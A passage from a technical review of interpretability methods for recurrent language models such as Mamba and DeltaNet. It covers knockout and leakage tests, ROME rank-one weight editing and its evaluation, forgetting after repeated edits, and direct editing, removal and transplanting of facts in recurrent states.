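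As in causal tracing, a window of a given size is coarser in a shallower model because it covers a larger share of the layers. Nine layers make up 37.5% of the smallest Mamba model but 14% of Mamba-2.8b. Endy and colleagues tried windows of one to fifteen layers, and the general pattern was the same for all of them. Larger windows gave stronger and smoother effects, while smaller ones gave short peaks at particular layers. They recommend smaller windows for smaller models.

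### When a knockout raises the right answer

Cutting the last token's link to itself gave the strangest result. In the original Mamba, it raised the right answer's probability to nearly 1 when the window covered the last nine layers, regardless of how probable the answer had been before. Endy and colleagues traced the increase to the last layer but did not explain it.

The entry $\alpha_{q,q}$ covers only what the last token writes to the state and immediately reads back. The model can still use the last token after the knockout, because the direct term $D$, the output gate and the residual stream are separate from this entry.

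One explanation is that the last layer normally makes the model's predictions less confident. The test included only facts that the model already answered correctly, so anything that made its likeliest answers even likelier would also raise the probability of the right answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and six others have 0.1 each. Multiplying all the logits by four raises the right answer's probability to 0.98 without the model recalling anything new.

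Prompts that the model gets wrong would test this explanation. If the same knockout pushes the wrong answer's probability toward 1, the last layer's self-link affects confidence rather than factual accuracy. If the right answer overtakes the wrong one, the link may interfere with recall. The ranking of the answers would therefore be more informative than the right answer's probability.

### Slow and fast channels

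Endy and colleagues also used knockouts to find which channels carry the subject's information. They sorted channels by the part of the decay set by the learned weights $A$, leaving out the step size. They called the slowest-decaying third context-dependent and the fastest-decaying third context-independent. They then cut the links from the subject to the last token in one group at a time.

In the original Mamba, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, cutting only the slow channels had much the same effect as cutting all of them, while cutting the fast ones had little or no effect. For links from the relation, the first token or the last token, however, cutting either group had a similar effect.

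The formula for $\alpha$ explains part of the result for the subject. Suppose the last token is five positions after the subject and every step size is 0.5. A channel with a decay rate of 0.1 retains 78% of what it stored at the subject, while one with a rate of 2 retains 0.7%. Setting the second channel's weight to zero therefore makes little difference, because the weight is already close to zero.

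So the experiment supports the view that slow channels carry the subject over a distance, but fast channels may still matter for recalling the fact, since they may help process the name at its own position. The grouping is also approximate because the step size varies by token and channel. Sorting channels by the decay measured between the subject and the last token would address this, and a random third of the channels would be a useful control.

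### Why the two teams reached different verdicts

Sharma and colleagues considered blocking a single link difficult in Mamba, while Endy and colleagues describe their approach as simple and natural. Yet within one layer, the two interventions are algebraically the same:

$$s_q - \alpha_{q,k} \odot c_k = \sum_{j \ne k} \alpha_{q,j} \odot c_j + D \odot c_q$$

The left side subtracts token $k$'s term, as Sharma and colleagues did, and the right side is the output after setting $\alpha_{q,k}$ to zero, as Endy and colleagues did. Over several layers, the two sides are equal only if the researcher recalculates each term after changing the layers below, instead of subtracting terms stored from an unmodified run.

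The teams had different criteria for success. Sharma and colleagues tested whether the model could still refer to the blocked token, and it often could. Endy and colleagues compared the effects of the knockout with the patterns known from transformers and found that it reproduced them for the subject. The results are compatible because a partial block can lower the answer's probability without removing all the information.

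The choice of tokens may also matter. Endy and colleagues blocked all the subject tokens together, which also stops most of the leakage within a name, because the entry for "Jordan" contains some information from "Michael" and the knockout removes both. The remaining leak comes mainly from the few tokens after the name. Sharma and colleagues describe blocking one token at a time, which leaves more ways for information to leak, but they give no numbers for these initial tests, so we can't tell how large the leak was.

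Endy and colleagues do not report a test for leakage. They attribute the supposed difficulty to "convolution and softmax layers", but Sharma and colleagues describe the obstacle as the SiLU after the convolution. Endy and colleagues also list the convolution as acting on each token independently, although it mixes neighboring tokens. The clear drops they found are still good evidence that the blocked entries carried useful information. Where they found little effect, the information may have passed through another path.

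### Choosing a knockout and testing for leaks

A stricter knockout for one pair of positions should be possible without splitting SiLU. In each blocked layer, one would compute the SSM output twice, once normally and once with $x_k$ averaged out, then use the second result for $s_q$ and the first for $s$ at every other position. Position $q$ would then receive nothing specific to $x_k$ through the convolution or the state, while other positions would receive everything as usual. In Mamba-2, one would also have to replace the step size at $k$, because it bypasses the convolution. Neither team reports trying this.

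| Question | Suitable knockout | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Does $q$ use what the state stored at position $k$? | Set $\alpha_{q,k}$ to zero | The convolution spreads token $k$ to other positions |
| Does any later token need $k$ from these layers? | Average out $x_k$ | Processing at $k$ changes too |
| Does $q$ itself need token $k$ from these layers? | Use the second computation only for $s_q$ | Other tokens can still pass the information on |

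One can measure leakage in a single layer by changing the token that the knockout is supposed to block. Let $x_k$ come from "Jordan" and $x'_k$ from "Pelé", with all other inputs to the layer the same. If $\tilde s_q$ is the output with the knockout, the leaked share is

$$L = \frac{\lVert \tilde s_q(x_k) - \tilde s_q(x'_k) \rVert}{\lVert s_q(x_k) - s_q(x'_k) \rVert}$$

A value of 0 means $q$ no longer responds to the change, and a value near 1 means the knockout has blocked almost nothing. Averaging out $x_k$ should give exactly 0 in the original Mamba for any $q$ after $k$. Setting $\alpha_{q,k}$ to zero generally won't give 0, because the next positions still contain $x_k$ and the step size at $k$ still affects older content.

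The same test works for a whole model. If a researcher blocks token $k$ from all later positions in every layer, replacing that token with another should not change the final logits. Any change beyond rounding error means there is a leak or a fault in the code. The test would not work for a block in only ten layers, since the other layers can legitimately pass on information about the token.

Researchers can also test behavior on a task whose answer can only come from the prompt. In a random sequence "A B … A", the model cannot guess B from general knowledge. If it still answers B after the researcher has zeroed B's entries for every later position in all layers, the information has leaked. The researcher can then zero the entries of the next three positions as well. If accuracy drops much more than it does when three unrelated positions are zeroed instead, this suggests that the information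 leaked through the convolution.

A drop can also come from damage unrelated to the missing information. An average vector may be unlike any real token's vector, and a readout with one term removed may be unlike any the model normally produces. Instead of using the average, one could take the replacement from a matched prompt, as Kale and colleagues do in hybrids. For example, one could put "Pelé" in place of "Jordan" in $x_k$. The knockout would then have the same advantages and limits as swapping names in activation patching.

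Blocking information between tokens in a hybrid model requires knocking out both the recurrent and attention routes, because attention can supply what a recurrent layer no longer does. When Afendulev and colleagues kept only the attention cache, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B retained 64% to 98% of their accuracy at retrieving items. With only the recurrent states, they retrieved none. When the context instead contained an instruction to answer in a particular language, keeping only the states preserved 70% to 80% of the models' accuracy at following it, while keeping only the cache preserved about 1%.

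With only the cache, the models could name the requested language when asked, but they still answered ordinary questions in English. A knockout can therefore stop a model from acting on information that it can still report. Afendulev and colleagues caution that discarding one store creates an unusual combination, which may account for part of the loss. They also exchanged states between two real contexts and found the same division. This is better evidence because both stores came from ordinary runs.

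## Rank-one editing of facts in Mamba's weights

Patches and knockouts last for a single run, so changing a fact permanently requires altering the model's weights. A common method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced together with causal tracing. They designed it for a transformer's MLP, which Mamba lacks, so Sharma and colleagues had to find another matrix to edit.

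### Treating a matrix as a memory

ROME treats a matrix $W$ as a memory that returns the value $Wk$ when it receives the key $k$. In GPT models, the edited matrix is the second one in an MLP. Its key is the MLP's inner activation, and its value is the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, Meng and colleagues take three steps:

1. They find the key $k_*$ by recording the matrix's input at the last token of "Space Needle". This input depends on the preceding text, so they average it over 50 short random prefixes that the model generates.
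2. They find the value $v_*$ by overwriting the matrix's output at that token and adjusting it by gradient descent until the model answers "Paris". The loss also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", which helps preserve what else it knows about the subject.
3. They change $W$ so that $k_*$ returns $v_*$, while altering the values of other keys as little as possible.

The second step is a form of activation patching in which the researcher optimizes the inserted value instead of copying it from another run. The third step makes the patch permanent, so it takes effect whenever the model reads the name.

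Let the columns of $K$ be keys from ordinary text. The new matrix $\hat W$ should minimize $\lVert(\hat W - W)K\rVert^2$, the total squared change in their values, subject to $\hat W k_* = v_*$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top, \qquad C = KK^\top$$

The matrix $C$ is the uncentered covariance of the keys, up to a constant that cancels out. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ and inserting the result into the constraint gives $\Lambda$, and the update is

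$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The added term is a single outer product, so it has rank one. If $C$ is the identity, the update is the delta rule that some recurrent layers apply to their states. Meng and colleagues derive the same formula by assuming that $W$ is already the best least-squares fit to its stored pairs, but it can also be derived without that assumption by minimizing the change in the values.

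The formula also gives the edit's effect on any other key $k$:

$$\hat W k = Wk + \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction is the share of the edit that $k$ receives. It should be close to 1 when the same subject appears in a different sentence and close to 0 for other subjects.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix, the key is $k_* = (1, 1)$, and the edit should change its value from $(1, 1)$ to $v_* = (1, 3)$. Ordinary keys vary more along the first coordinate than along the second, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$ and $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_* = 1.25$, which gives

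$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&2.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix maps $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 3)$, as required. A slightly different key for the same subject, $(0.9, 1.1)$, receives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 106% of the change. An unrelated subject with the key $(1, -0.2)$ receives only 4%.

The covariance directs the edit toward coordinates that ordinary text uses less. Without it, the row vector would be $(0.5, 0.5)$, the unrelated subject would receive 40% of the change, and the total squared change over ordinary keys would be 5 instead of 3.2.

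### Three matrices to choose from

A Mamba layer has three large projections that a researcher can edit this way. The first is $W_x$, which Sharma and colleagues call $W_a$. The table gives their sizes in Mamba-2.8b.

| Edited matrix | Key at the subject's last token | Value | What changes in this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_x$, into the convolution and SSM | Rescaled residual stream $\hat r$, 2,560 numbers | $x$, 5,120 numbers | The output at this token, and the state from here on |
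| $W_g$, into the output gate | The same $\hat r$ | The gate before SiLU, 5,120 numbers | The output at this token |
| $W_o$, out of the layer | $s \odot g$, 5,120 numbers | $o$, 2,560 numbers | The output at this token |

$W_o$ is the closest counterpart to the matrix that ROME edits in a transformer, since both take the layer's inner activations as input and write directly to the residual stream. An edit to $W_o$ can therefore add any vector to the residual stream at the subject. It doesn't change the layer's own state, although higher layers may write the new information to theirs.

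An edit to $W_g$ is more constrained because the gate only multiplies the SSM output $s$. If a channel's $s$ is 0, no gate value can produce a signal there. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so a gate that reverses a channel's sign also shrinks its signal to at most about 28% of its size. The same gate value can also have opposite effects in two contexts, because $s$ depends on the preceding text. For example, with a gate of 4, a channel contributes 2 when $s$ is 0.5 and −2 when $s$ is −0.5.

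An edit to $W_x$ has the widest effect. Like a patch to $x$ at the last token of the name, it can change what that token and the next three write to the state and how much older content they erase, so every later token reads from a different state.

ROME's guarantee is also weaker for this matrix. The formula minimizes the change in $x$ on ordinary text, but a small change in $x$ can have a large effect on the state if it shifts the step size. An equally small change in the output of $W_o$ only adds a small vector to the residual stream.

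### Editing scores in Mamba and Pythia

Sharma and colleagues edited each of the three matrices across Mamba-2.8b's layers, using the first 2,000 records of CounterFact. Meng and colleagues built this dataset from 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. Take an edit that makes Emmanuel Macron the president of England instead of France:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives "England" a higher probability than "France" on the original prompt.
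- Generalization is the share of rephrased prompts about Macron for which the same is true.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as another French president, for which the correct answer remains more probable than "England".

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one poor result lowers it sharply. An editing method with 100% efficacy, 40% generalization and 80% specificity scores 63, while the ordinary average would be 73.

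All three matrices gave high overall scores over a range of early to middle layers. The differences between them were as follows:

- $W_x$ generalized poorly in early layers.
- $W_g$ did well in early layers, but efficacy and generalization dropped suddenly at some middle layers. Generalization and the overall score fell after about layer 43.
- $W_o$ also declined after about layer 43, but had the best generalization and overall score, with competitive specificity.

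The gate may be unreliable because $s$ depends on context. Edits to $W_x$ may be weak because ROME averages over text before the subject but keeps the words after it fixed. An edit to $W_x$ also acts through the writes and readouts at those later words, which a paraphrase replaces. But this doesn't explain why the weakness is limited to early layers. Sharma and colleagues attribute it to poor specificity on their project page, but in their paper they attribute it to poor generalization and relate it to the path-blocking results.

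For comparison, Sharma and colleagues edited the second MLP matrix of Pythia-2.8b. They found that edits to $W_o$ in Mamba resemble such edits in Pythia and GPT models, with good generalization and specificity over a range of layers. They present both sweeps as curves without listing the scores, so the size of the difference between Mamba and Pythia is hard to judge.

Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 records on GPT-2 XL and 2,000 on GPT-J, and their results are a rough guide to what counts as a high score.

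| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Specificity is below 100 even without an edit because the models get some facts about the similar subjects wrong. Relative to that baseline, ROME lowered specificity by 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J. Ordinary fine-tuning also made the models give the new answer, but it lowered specificity in GPT-2 XL by nearly 38 points.

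### Whether tracing predicts where edits work

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to edit. When they then tried edits at many layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, the edits generalized best at the last subject token, with a peak at layer 18. This roughly matches the early site in their tracing results, and they took the match as evidence that the middle MLP layers store facts.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this reasoning by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J and editing each one at nine layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effect for that fact. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance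 in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

In these experiments, edits raised the new answer's probability by more than 96% of the possible amount on average at every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain within most layers. But the result also held for paraphrases and similar subjects, for GPT-2 XL, and for other editing methods. When Hase and colleagues tried related tasks, such as erasing or amplifying a fact, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

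They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, so it can work in a layer that doesn't normally store the fact. They still credit tracing with identifying the last subject token as the right position to edit.

The Mamba results partly support each side. In the tracing experiments, the vector at the end of the name stopped affecting the answer around layer 46, and edits to $W_g$ and $W_o$ lost much of their effect after about layer 43. Both edits change the layer's output only at tokens that match the key, mainly the end of the name, so they work only if a higher layer moves the new fact from there to the end of the prompt. An edit to $W_x$ changes the state directly and can affect the last token within the same layer, which may be why Sharma and colleagues do not report the same decline for it.

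Tracing was less useful for choosing a layer within that range. The path-blocking experiment suggested that Mamba has added most of the information needed at the name's position by about layer 28. Yet edits to $W_o$ kept working well beyond that layer, which fits the idea that an edit can override a fact after the model has retrieved it.

Causal tracing did not clearly identify the best matrix either. Restoring $g$ has its larger effect at the name, as restoring an MLP's output does in a transformer, and Sharma and colleagues note that this could point to $W_g$. They attribute the better results for $W_o$ to the stronger effect of restoring $o$. But if $W_g$ had worked best, they could have cited the effect of $g$ at the name instead. Because they chose their explanation after seeing the editing scores, it is weak evidence that tracing can predict those scores.

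Both comparisons also average over many facts, a practice Hase and colleagues criticized. A better test would trace each fact in Mamba, edit it at many layers, and check whether that fact's tracing effect predicts the edit's success after accounting for the layer and matrix. Sharma and colleagues do not report such a test.

### What happens after many edits

ROME stores one fact at a time, but a model in use would need many corrections. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J up to 1,000 times in a row. Almost every new edit succeeded until a breaking point, which came after 100 to 1,000 edits. Well before then, the models had begun to forget earlier edits and to change their answers about similar subjects.

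The leakage formula suggests why forgetting is gradual at first. If each edit shifts the value stored for every other edited subject by 5% of the size of a typical edit, in a random direction, then 99 further edits move the first subject's value by about √99 × 5%, or half the size of an edit.

Gupta and colleagues traced the sudden breakdown instead to single "disabling edits", after which the model could no longer accept new edits, recall old ones or perform other tasks. These edits changed the layer's weights about 400 times as much as normal ones.

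*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) attributes this to an inconsistency in ROME's code, which used the key averaged over prefixes in some places and the key from the original prompt alone in others. With a single key, the denominator $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$ is always positive, but with two different keys it can be close to zero, which makes the update enormous. Using one kind of key throughout preserved GPT-J's performance much better over repeated edits.

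*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) found that the repair created a smaller problem, in which some prompts without a prefix have keys too different from the averaged ones to retrieve the new value. Adding a random prefix to these prompts at test time raised efficacy in GPT-2 XL to 100%, but generalization for these cases was only 17%. Mamba could have the same mismatch because the key for $W_o$ includes the SSM output, which depends on the state left by the preceding text. At the start of a text, that state is empty.

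Repeated edits also damage abilities unrelated to the edited facts. In *Navigating the Dual Facets*, Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024) edited LLaMA-2-7B and tested it on eight benchmarks, including code, mathematics and reading comprehension.

| ROME edits made | Benchmark average | Newest edit recalled | All edits so far recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7 | | |
| 1 | 32.5 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 32.6 | 93% | 67% |
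| 20 | 26.8 | 90% | 53% |
| 100 | 18.3 | 93% | 52% |

The newest edit succeeds about as often after 100 edits as after ten, so testing only that edit would hide the damage. Lin and colleagues also tested GRACE, which stores edits in a separate lookup table instead of changing the weights. After 100 edits with GRACE, the model's benchmark scores were unchanged and it recalled 99.8% of the edits, but only 30.2% when the questions were rephrased.

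### Free-form answers

CounterFact's efficacy score is lenient because it compares the probabilities of only two answers. An edit that raises "England" to 2% and lowers "France" to 1% counts as a success, even if the model would write something else.

Other tests check the whole answer but use teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct answer as part of its input and predicts each word from the correct words before it (*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, 2026). An early mistake therefore cannot lead to further mistakes, as it can when a model writes freely. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the two procedures and found that every editing method did worse when the model generated its own answer, with the largest drops among the weaker methods.

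The format of the prompt also matters. After Gupta and colleagues edited facts phrased as questions, the model had to complete statements instead, and it failed to give the new answer in about 70% of cases.

Edits for longer answers can also fail in a new architecture, even when the same edit location works. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that editing the MLP at the last subject token is a sound starting point in models that fill in masked words. But edits with answers of several tokens often failed, because the researchers had optimized them with the whole answer masked, while the model reveals the answer in stages. Including these intermediate stages in the optimization largely solved the problem. In Mamba, each word of an answer changes the state before the model produces the next word, so a value optimized only for the first word might fail on later ones.

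### Reversed and implied facts

An edited model should also correctly answer questions whose answers depend on the new fact. Benchmarks such as MQuAKE and RippleEdits test this. If an edit makes Macron the president of England, for example, the model should answer that the capital of the country he leads is London.

Meng and colleagues acknowledged that ROME stores a fact in only one direction, so storing the reverse requires a second edit. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, report that published editors for left-to-right models improve answers to reversed questions by less than three percentage points. Their editor for diffusion models stores a separate value for each direction. It raised accuracy on reversed questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in one model and from 20.3% to 83.6% in another.

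Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to reading order. In a left-to-right model, the vector at the subject cannot depend on the words that follow, so the key represents the subject and the text before it. The same should be true of Mamba. "The president of England is" does not contain Macron's name, so nothing in the prompt closely matches the edited key.

A successful edit can also lead a model to generate other false claims that fit the edited fact but were not part of the edit. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine.

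### Missing tests on recurrent models

No one seems to have published tests of repeated weight edits, free-form answers after an edit, or implied facts on a recurrent language model. All the results above come from transformers, and Sharma and colleagues measured only efficacy, generalization and specificity. Wang and Reid's more recent work on Mamba edits activations rather than weights.

The standard tests would also miss a kind of damage specific to recurrent models. If an edit to $W_x$ makes the layer erase much of its state whenever it reads "Michael Jordan", CounterFact's specificity prompts might not reveal the harm, because they are about other subjects and don't contain the edited name. A test for this could begin a text with a code number, mention Jordan later, and then ask for the code. If the edited model gets the code wrong when the text mentions Jordan but not when it mentions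 Pelé, the edit has damaged its memory of earlier text. Running the same test on edits to $W_o$ would show whether leaving the layer's own state unchanged avoids the problem.

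## Editing the state instead of the weights

Editing a model's recurrent state changes only what the model has stored about the text it is reading, whereas a weight edit changes its answers in every text that mentions the subject. Suppose a model has read that Alice is in the garden, and a researcher edits its state so that it answers "office" when asked where she is. The weights stay the same, and the next conversation starts without the edit. The edit lasts in the current conversation until it decays or a later sentence about Alice overwrites it.

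Paulo and colleagues also change the state, but they add a fixed steering vector whatever the state contains. This can shift the language or tone of a response, but it does not replace the value stored under a particular key.

### The delta rule as a rank-one edit

DeltaNet first reads the value that the state returns for the new key, then writes only the correction:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t (v_t - h_{t-1}^\top k_t)^\top = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,h_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

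The write strength $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 1. Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the old state by a decay factor $\alpha_t$:

$$h_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,h_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

To compare this with ROME, let $W = h_{t-1}^\top$, so that $Wk$ is the value returned for key $k$. If the key has length one, $\beta$ is 1 and there is no decay, the delta rule becomes

$$\hat W = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^\top$$

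ROME's update replaces the last $k_*$ with $C^{-1}k_*$ and divides by $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$. If the key covariance $C$ is the identity, the divisor is 1 and the two formulas are the same. A DeltaNet layer therefore makes a small edit of this form to its state at every token.

Unlike ROME, the delta rule does not account for the directions other keys use. *FG²-GDN* (Sun, Hu et al., 2026) describes the rule as one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the value the state returns and the new value.

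*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that the decay in Gated DeltaNet applies to the whole state, while the delta correction is specific to one key. A researcher who edits the state by hand can leave out the decay.

Wan and colleagues also show that a key shorter than unit length reduces the effective write strength from $\beta$ to $\beta\lVert k\rVert^2$. Averaging a key over several prompts, as ROME does, can shorten it. For example, two unit-length keys with a cosine similarity of 0.6 have an average with a squared length of 0.8, so a full-strength write replaces only 80% of the old value. Rescaling the average to unit length solves this. Wan and colleagues faced the same problem when they compressed keys into fewer dimensions. Compensating for the lost length raised retrieval accuracy by 7.6 and 11.1 percentage points in two versions of their method.

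### How an edit affects similar keys

Suppose the state is the identity matrix, so every key returns itself. We want the key (1, 0) to return (0, 1) instead. The correction is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the output for every other key changes by this correction multiplied by that key's overlap with (1, 0).

| Key | Overlap with the edited key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
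| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edited key returns exactly the new value, and the key at right angles to it is unaffected. The third key's value changes by 60% of the correction, even though the edit did not target it.

A researcher could protect that key by replacing $k_*^\top$ in the update with the row (1, −0.75). Its product with (1, 0) is still 1, but its product with (0.6, 0.8) is 0, so the third key keeps its value. However, the key (0, 1) now returns (0.75, 0.25), because an edit in two dimensions cannot protect both keys. With 128 dimensions per key, as in Qwen3.5, a researcher could protect up to 127 other keys exactly, provided the edited key is not a linear combination of them. ROME's formula, with a covariance estimated from the keys in the current text, would trade off protection among all those keys. These options follow from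 the algebra, and the experiments below do not test them.

A different update rule could also reduce the interference. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) proposes one that leaves a stored key-value pair intact if either its key or its value is orthogonal to that of the new pair, whereas the ordinary delta rule requires the keys to be orthogonal.

### Separate erase and write gates

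In Gated DeltaNet, $\beta$ controls both how much of the old value the layer erases and how much of the new one it writes. Gated DeltaNet-2, which Hatamizadeh and colleagues introduced in May 2026, uses an erase gate $b_t$ with one entry per key dimension and a write gate $w_t$ with one entry per value dimension:

$$h_t = \big(I - k_t (b_t \odot k_t)^\top\big) D_t h_{t-1} + k_t (w_t \odot v_t)^\top$$

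$D_t$ is a diagonal matrix with a separate decay factor for each key dimension. Without decay, and with a key of length one, a query for that key now returns

$$h_{t-1}^\top\big((1-b_t)\odot k_t\big) + w_t \odot v_t$$

The layer therefore replaces the old value exactly only if the erase gate is 1 wherever the key is nonzero and the write gate is 1 throughout. For example, suppose the state is the identity, the key is (0.6, 0.8), the erase gate is (1, 0) and the write gate is zero. The layer then erases the first component of the value and writes nothing, so the returned value changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8).

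A researcher who overwrites the array directly can ignore these gates, but they affect how long the edit lasts. As in Mamba, later writes cancel out of the difference $\delta_t$ between the edited and unedited states:

$$\delta_t = \big(I - k_t (b_t \odot k_t)^\top\big) D_t\, \delta_{t-1}$$

Within one layer, how well an edit survives depends only on later keys, erase gates and decays, not on the write gate. The write gate can still affect the answer. If a later token about the same subject writes strongly but erases little, the layer returns a mixture of the edited value and the new one. This prediction, like the formula for $\delta_t$, is derived, not tested experimentally.

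In some designs, a token can erase content stored under a different key from the one it writes to. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026), from the Qwen team, adds an erase step with its own learned direction, and RWKV-7 has a separate removal key, as *SANE* (2026) describes. In such models, a later token could delete an edited fact while storing something unrelated.

### A procedure for changing one fact

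Suppose a prompt lists "cat 6 dog 3 fox 8" and later asks for the value of "dog". To change the stored 3 to a 5 in a delta-rule layer, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Patch or zero the state of each layer just before the question to find one that the answer depends on.
2. Record the keys around "dog 3" and the query at the question. Choose the key $k_*$ that matches the query and whose write affects the answer.
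3. Let the model read on until it has stored the original pair, which may happen one token after the 3.
4. Take the new value $v_*$ from the corresponding position in "cat 6 dog 5 fox 8".
5. Rescale $k_*$ to length one and replace $h$ with $h + k_*(v_* - h^\top k_*)^\top$.
6. Continue from the edited state without rereading the list.
7. Ask for "dog", then in separate copies of the run ask for "cat" and "fox", and repeat all three questions after longer stretches of text.

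In *Constant-Memory Recall*, Larson (2026) trained a two-layer variant of DeltaNet with 14 million parameters to remember 32 random pairs. The model answered 99.95% of questions correctly. Setting the first layer's state to zero before the question reduced accuracy to 3.4% or less in all three trained models, compared with 3.1% for guessing. Zeroing the second layer's state had almost no effect.

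The second step needs care because the edit produces the exact correction when the state is read with the key, but the model reads it with the query. If the key and query both have length one and their cosine similarity is 0.8, the readout changes by only 80% of the correction.

An edit can also come too early, before the layer has stored the original pair. This happens if the researcher writes the 5 at the token "3" but the layer stores the pair at "fox". An additive layer such as Mamba's then holds both values, while a delta-rule layer can overwrite the 5 with the 3. Patching studies found this delay in storage in Mamba. Delta-rule models often apply separate convolutions to keys and values, so their timing has to be tested separately.

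The software can also invalidate the comparison. The Qwen3.5 code changes the recurrent state in place, so without a fresh copy, each test would start with the previous test's edits. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, therefore copied the model's memory before every test.

In Larson's results, recall stayed above 99.8% with up to 1,798 tokens before the question, but the added text was repetitive filler with no new pairs. New pairs with similar keys could overwrite an edit that survives filler, so the last step needs to test both kinds of text.

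No one seems to have published a test of the whole procedure on a fact in a pretrained model. The formula in the fifth step and the predictions about timing were derived rather than tested experimentally. Experiments have tested other ways to remove, replace and transplant parts of a state.

### Removing a fact after the model has read on

When a memory is updated only by addition, subtracting a fact's writes can be enough to remove the fact. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) tests this with five facts per text and keys computed directly from the tokens. Accuracy on the removed fact fell from 82.5% to 4.3%, compared with 3.8% for guessing. Accuracy on the other four facts was 84.1%.

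Removal is harder in a deep pretrained model. Ramesh (2026), in *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention*, studied it mainly in Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter hybrid with 20 delta-rule layers and 7 attention layers. Ramesh measured the change a record made to the states just after the model read it, carried that change through the later decays and erasures, and subtracted the result. The goal was to reach the state the model would have had without the record.

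The calculation was accurate to about six parts in a million when the later inputs to each layer were held fixed, but the subtraction removed little of the record's effect in ordinary runs. After 4,096 more tokens, the record still accounted for a median difference of 4.5% of the state's size, and the subtraction reduced this to 4.4%. Subtracting the original difference without adjusting it for later updates left 27.5%, far more than making no edit.

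The subtraction fails because the record, like any patch, also changes what the higher layers write and erase at later tokens. Rereading only the first half of the later text without the record and correcting for the rest still left 56% of the original difference.

However, a mismatch in the state does not mean that the model can still recall the record. In Mamba-2, the record had raised the log-probability of the secret by 0.55 nats. After the correction, the log-probability was 0.23 nats lower than if the model had never seen the record. In RWKV-7, the effect went from 0.79 to −0.30 nats, so the correction removed the preference for the secret in both models but overshot. In the hybrid Falcon-H1, the effect fell only from 0.80 to 0.77 nats, probably because the attention cache still contained the record.

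In Kimi Linear, Ramesh therefore tested hiding the record from attention as well. The table shows the results for 40 texts, each with a code to be removed. The last column measures how well someone who already suspects a particular code can confirm it from the model's probabilities. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Codes still given | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
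| Tell the model to forget | 33 of 40 | 1.000 |
| Hide the record from attention | 0 | 0.740 |
| Hide it and correct the states | 0 | 0.519 |
| Return to a saved state and reread the rest | 0 | 0.500 |

All four methods preserved the model's answers about other records. Those records came before the deleted one, so this test does not cover facts stored later.

Returning to a saved state reproduced the intended state exactly, and in all 12 tests of corrections, the model gave the new value. Ramesh's direct correction was also slower, taking 9.4 milliseconds per later token compared with 1.3 for rereading, and the data it needed took up more space than a saved recurrent state after about 88 tokens. Rereading is therefore the better way to delete a record when the earlier text is available. Direct edits are more useful for testing what a particular part of the state does.

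### Transplanting and merging whole states

Villani (2026), in *LatentPort*, moved states between Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which have different weights but recurrent states of the same shape. The smaller model read 4,096 tokens from each of 64 books, and its memory was transferred to the larger model, which then predicted the next 64 tokens. A fitted linear map translated the attention cache, while the recurrent states and convolution inputs could be copied directly.

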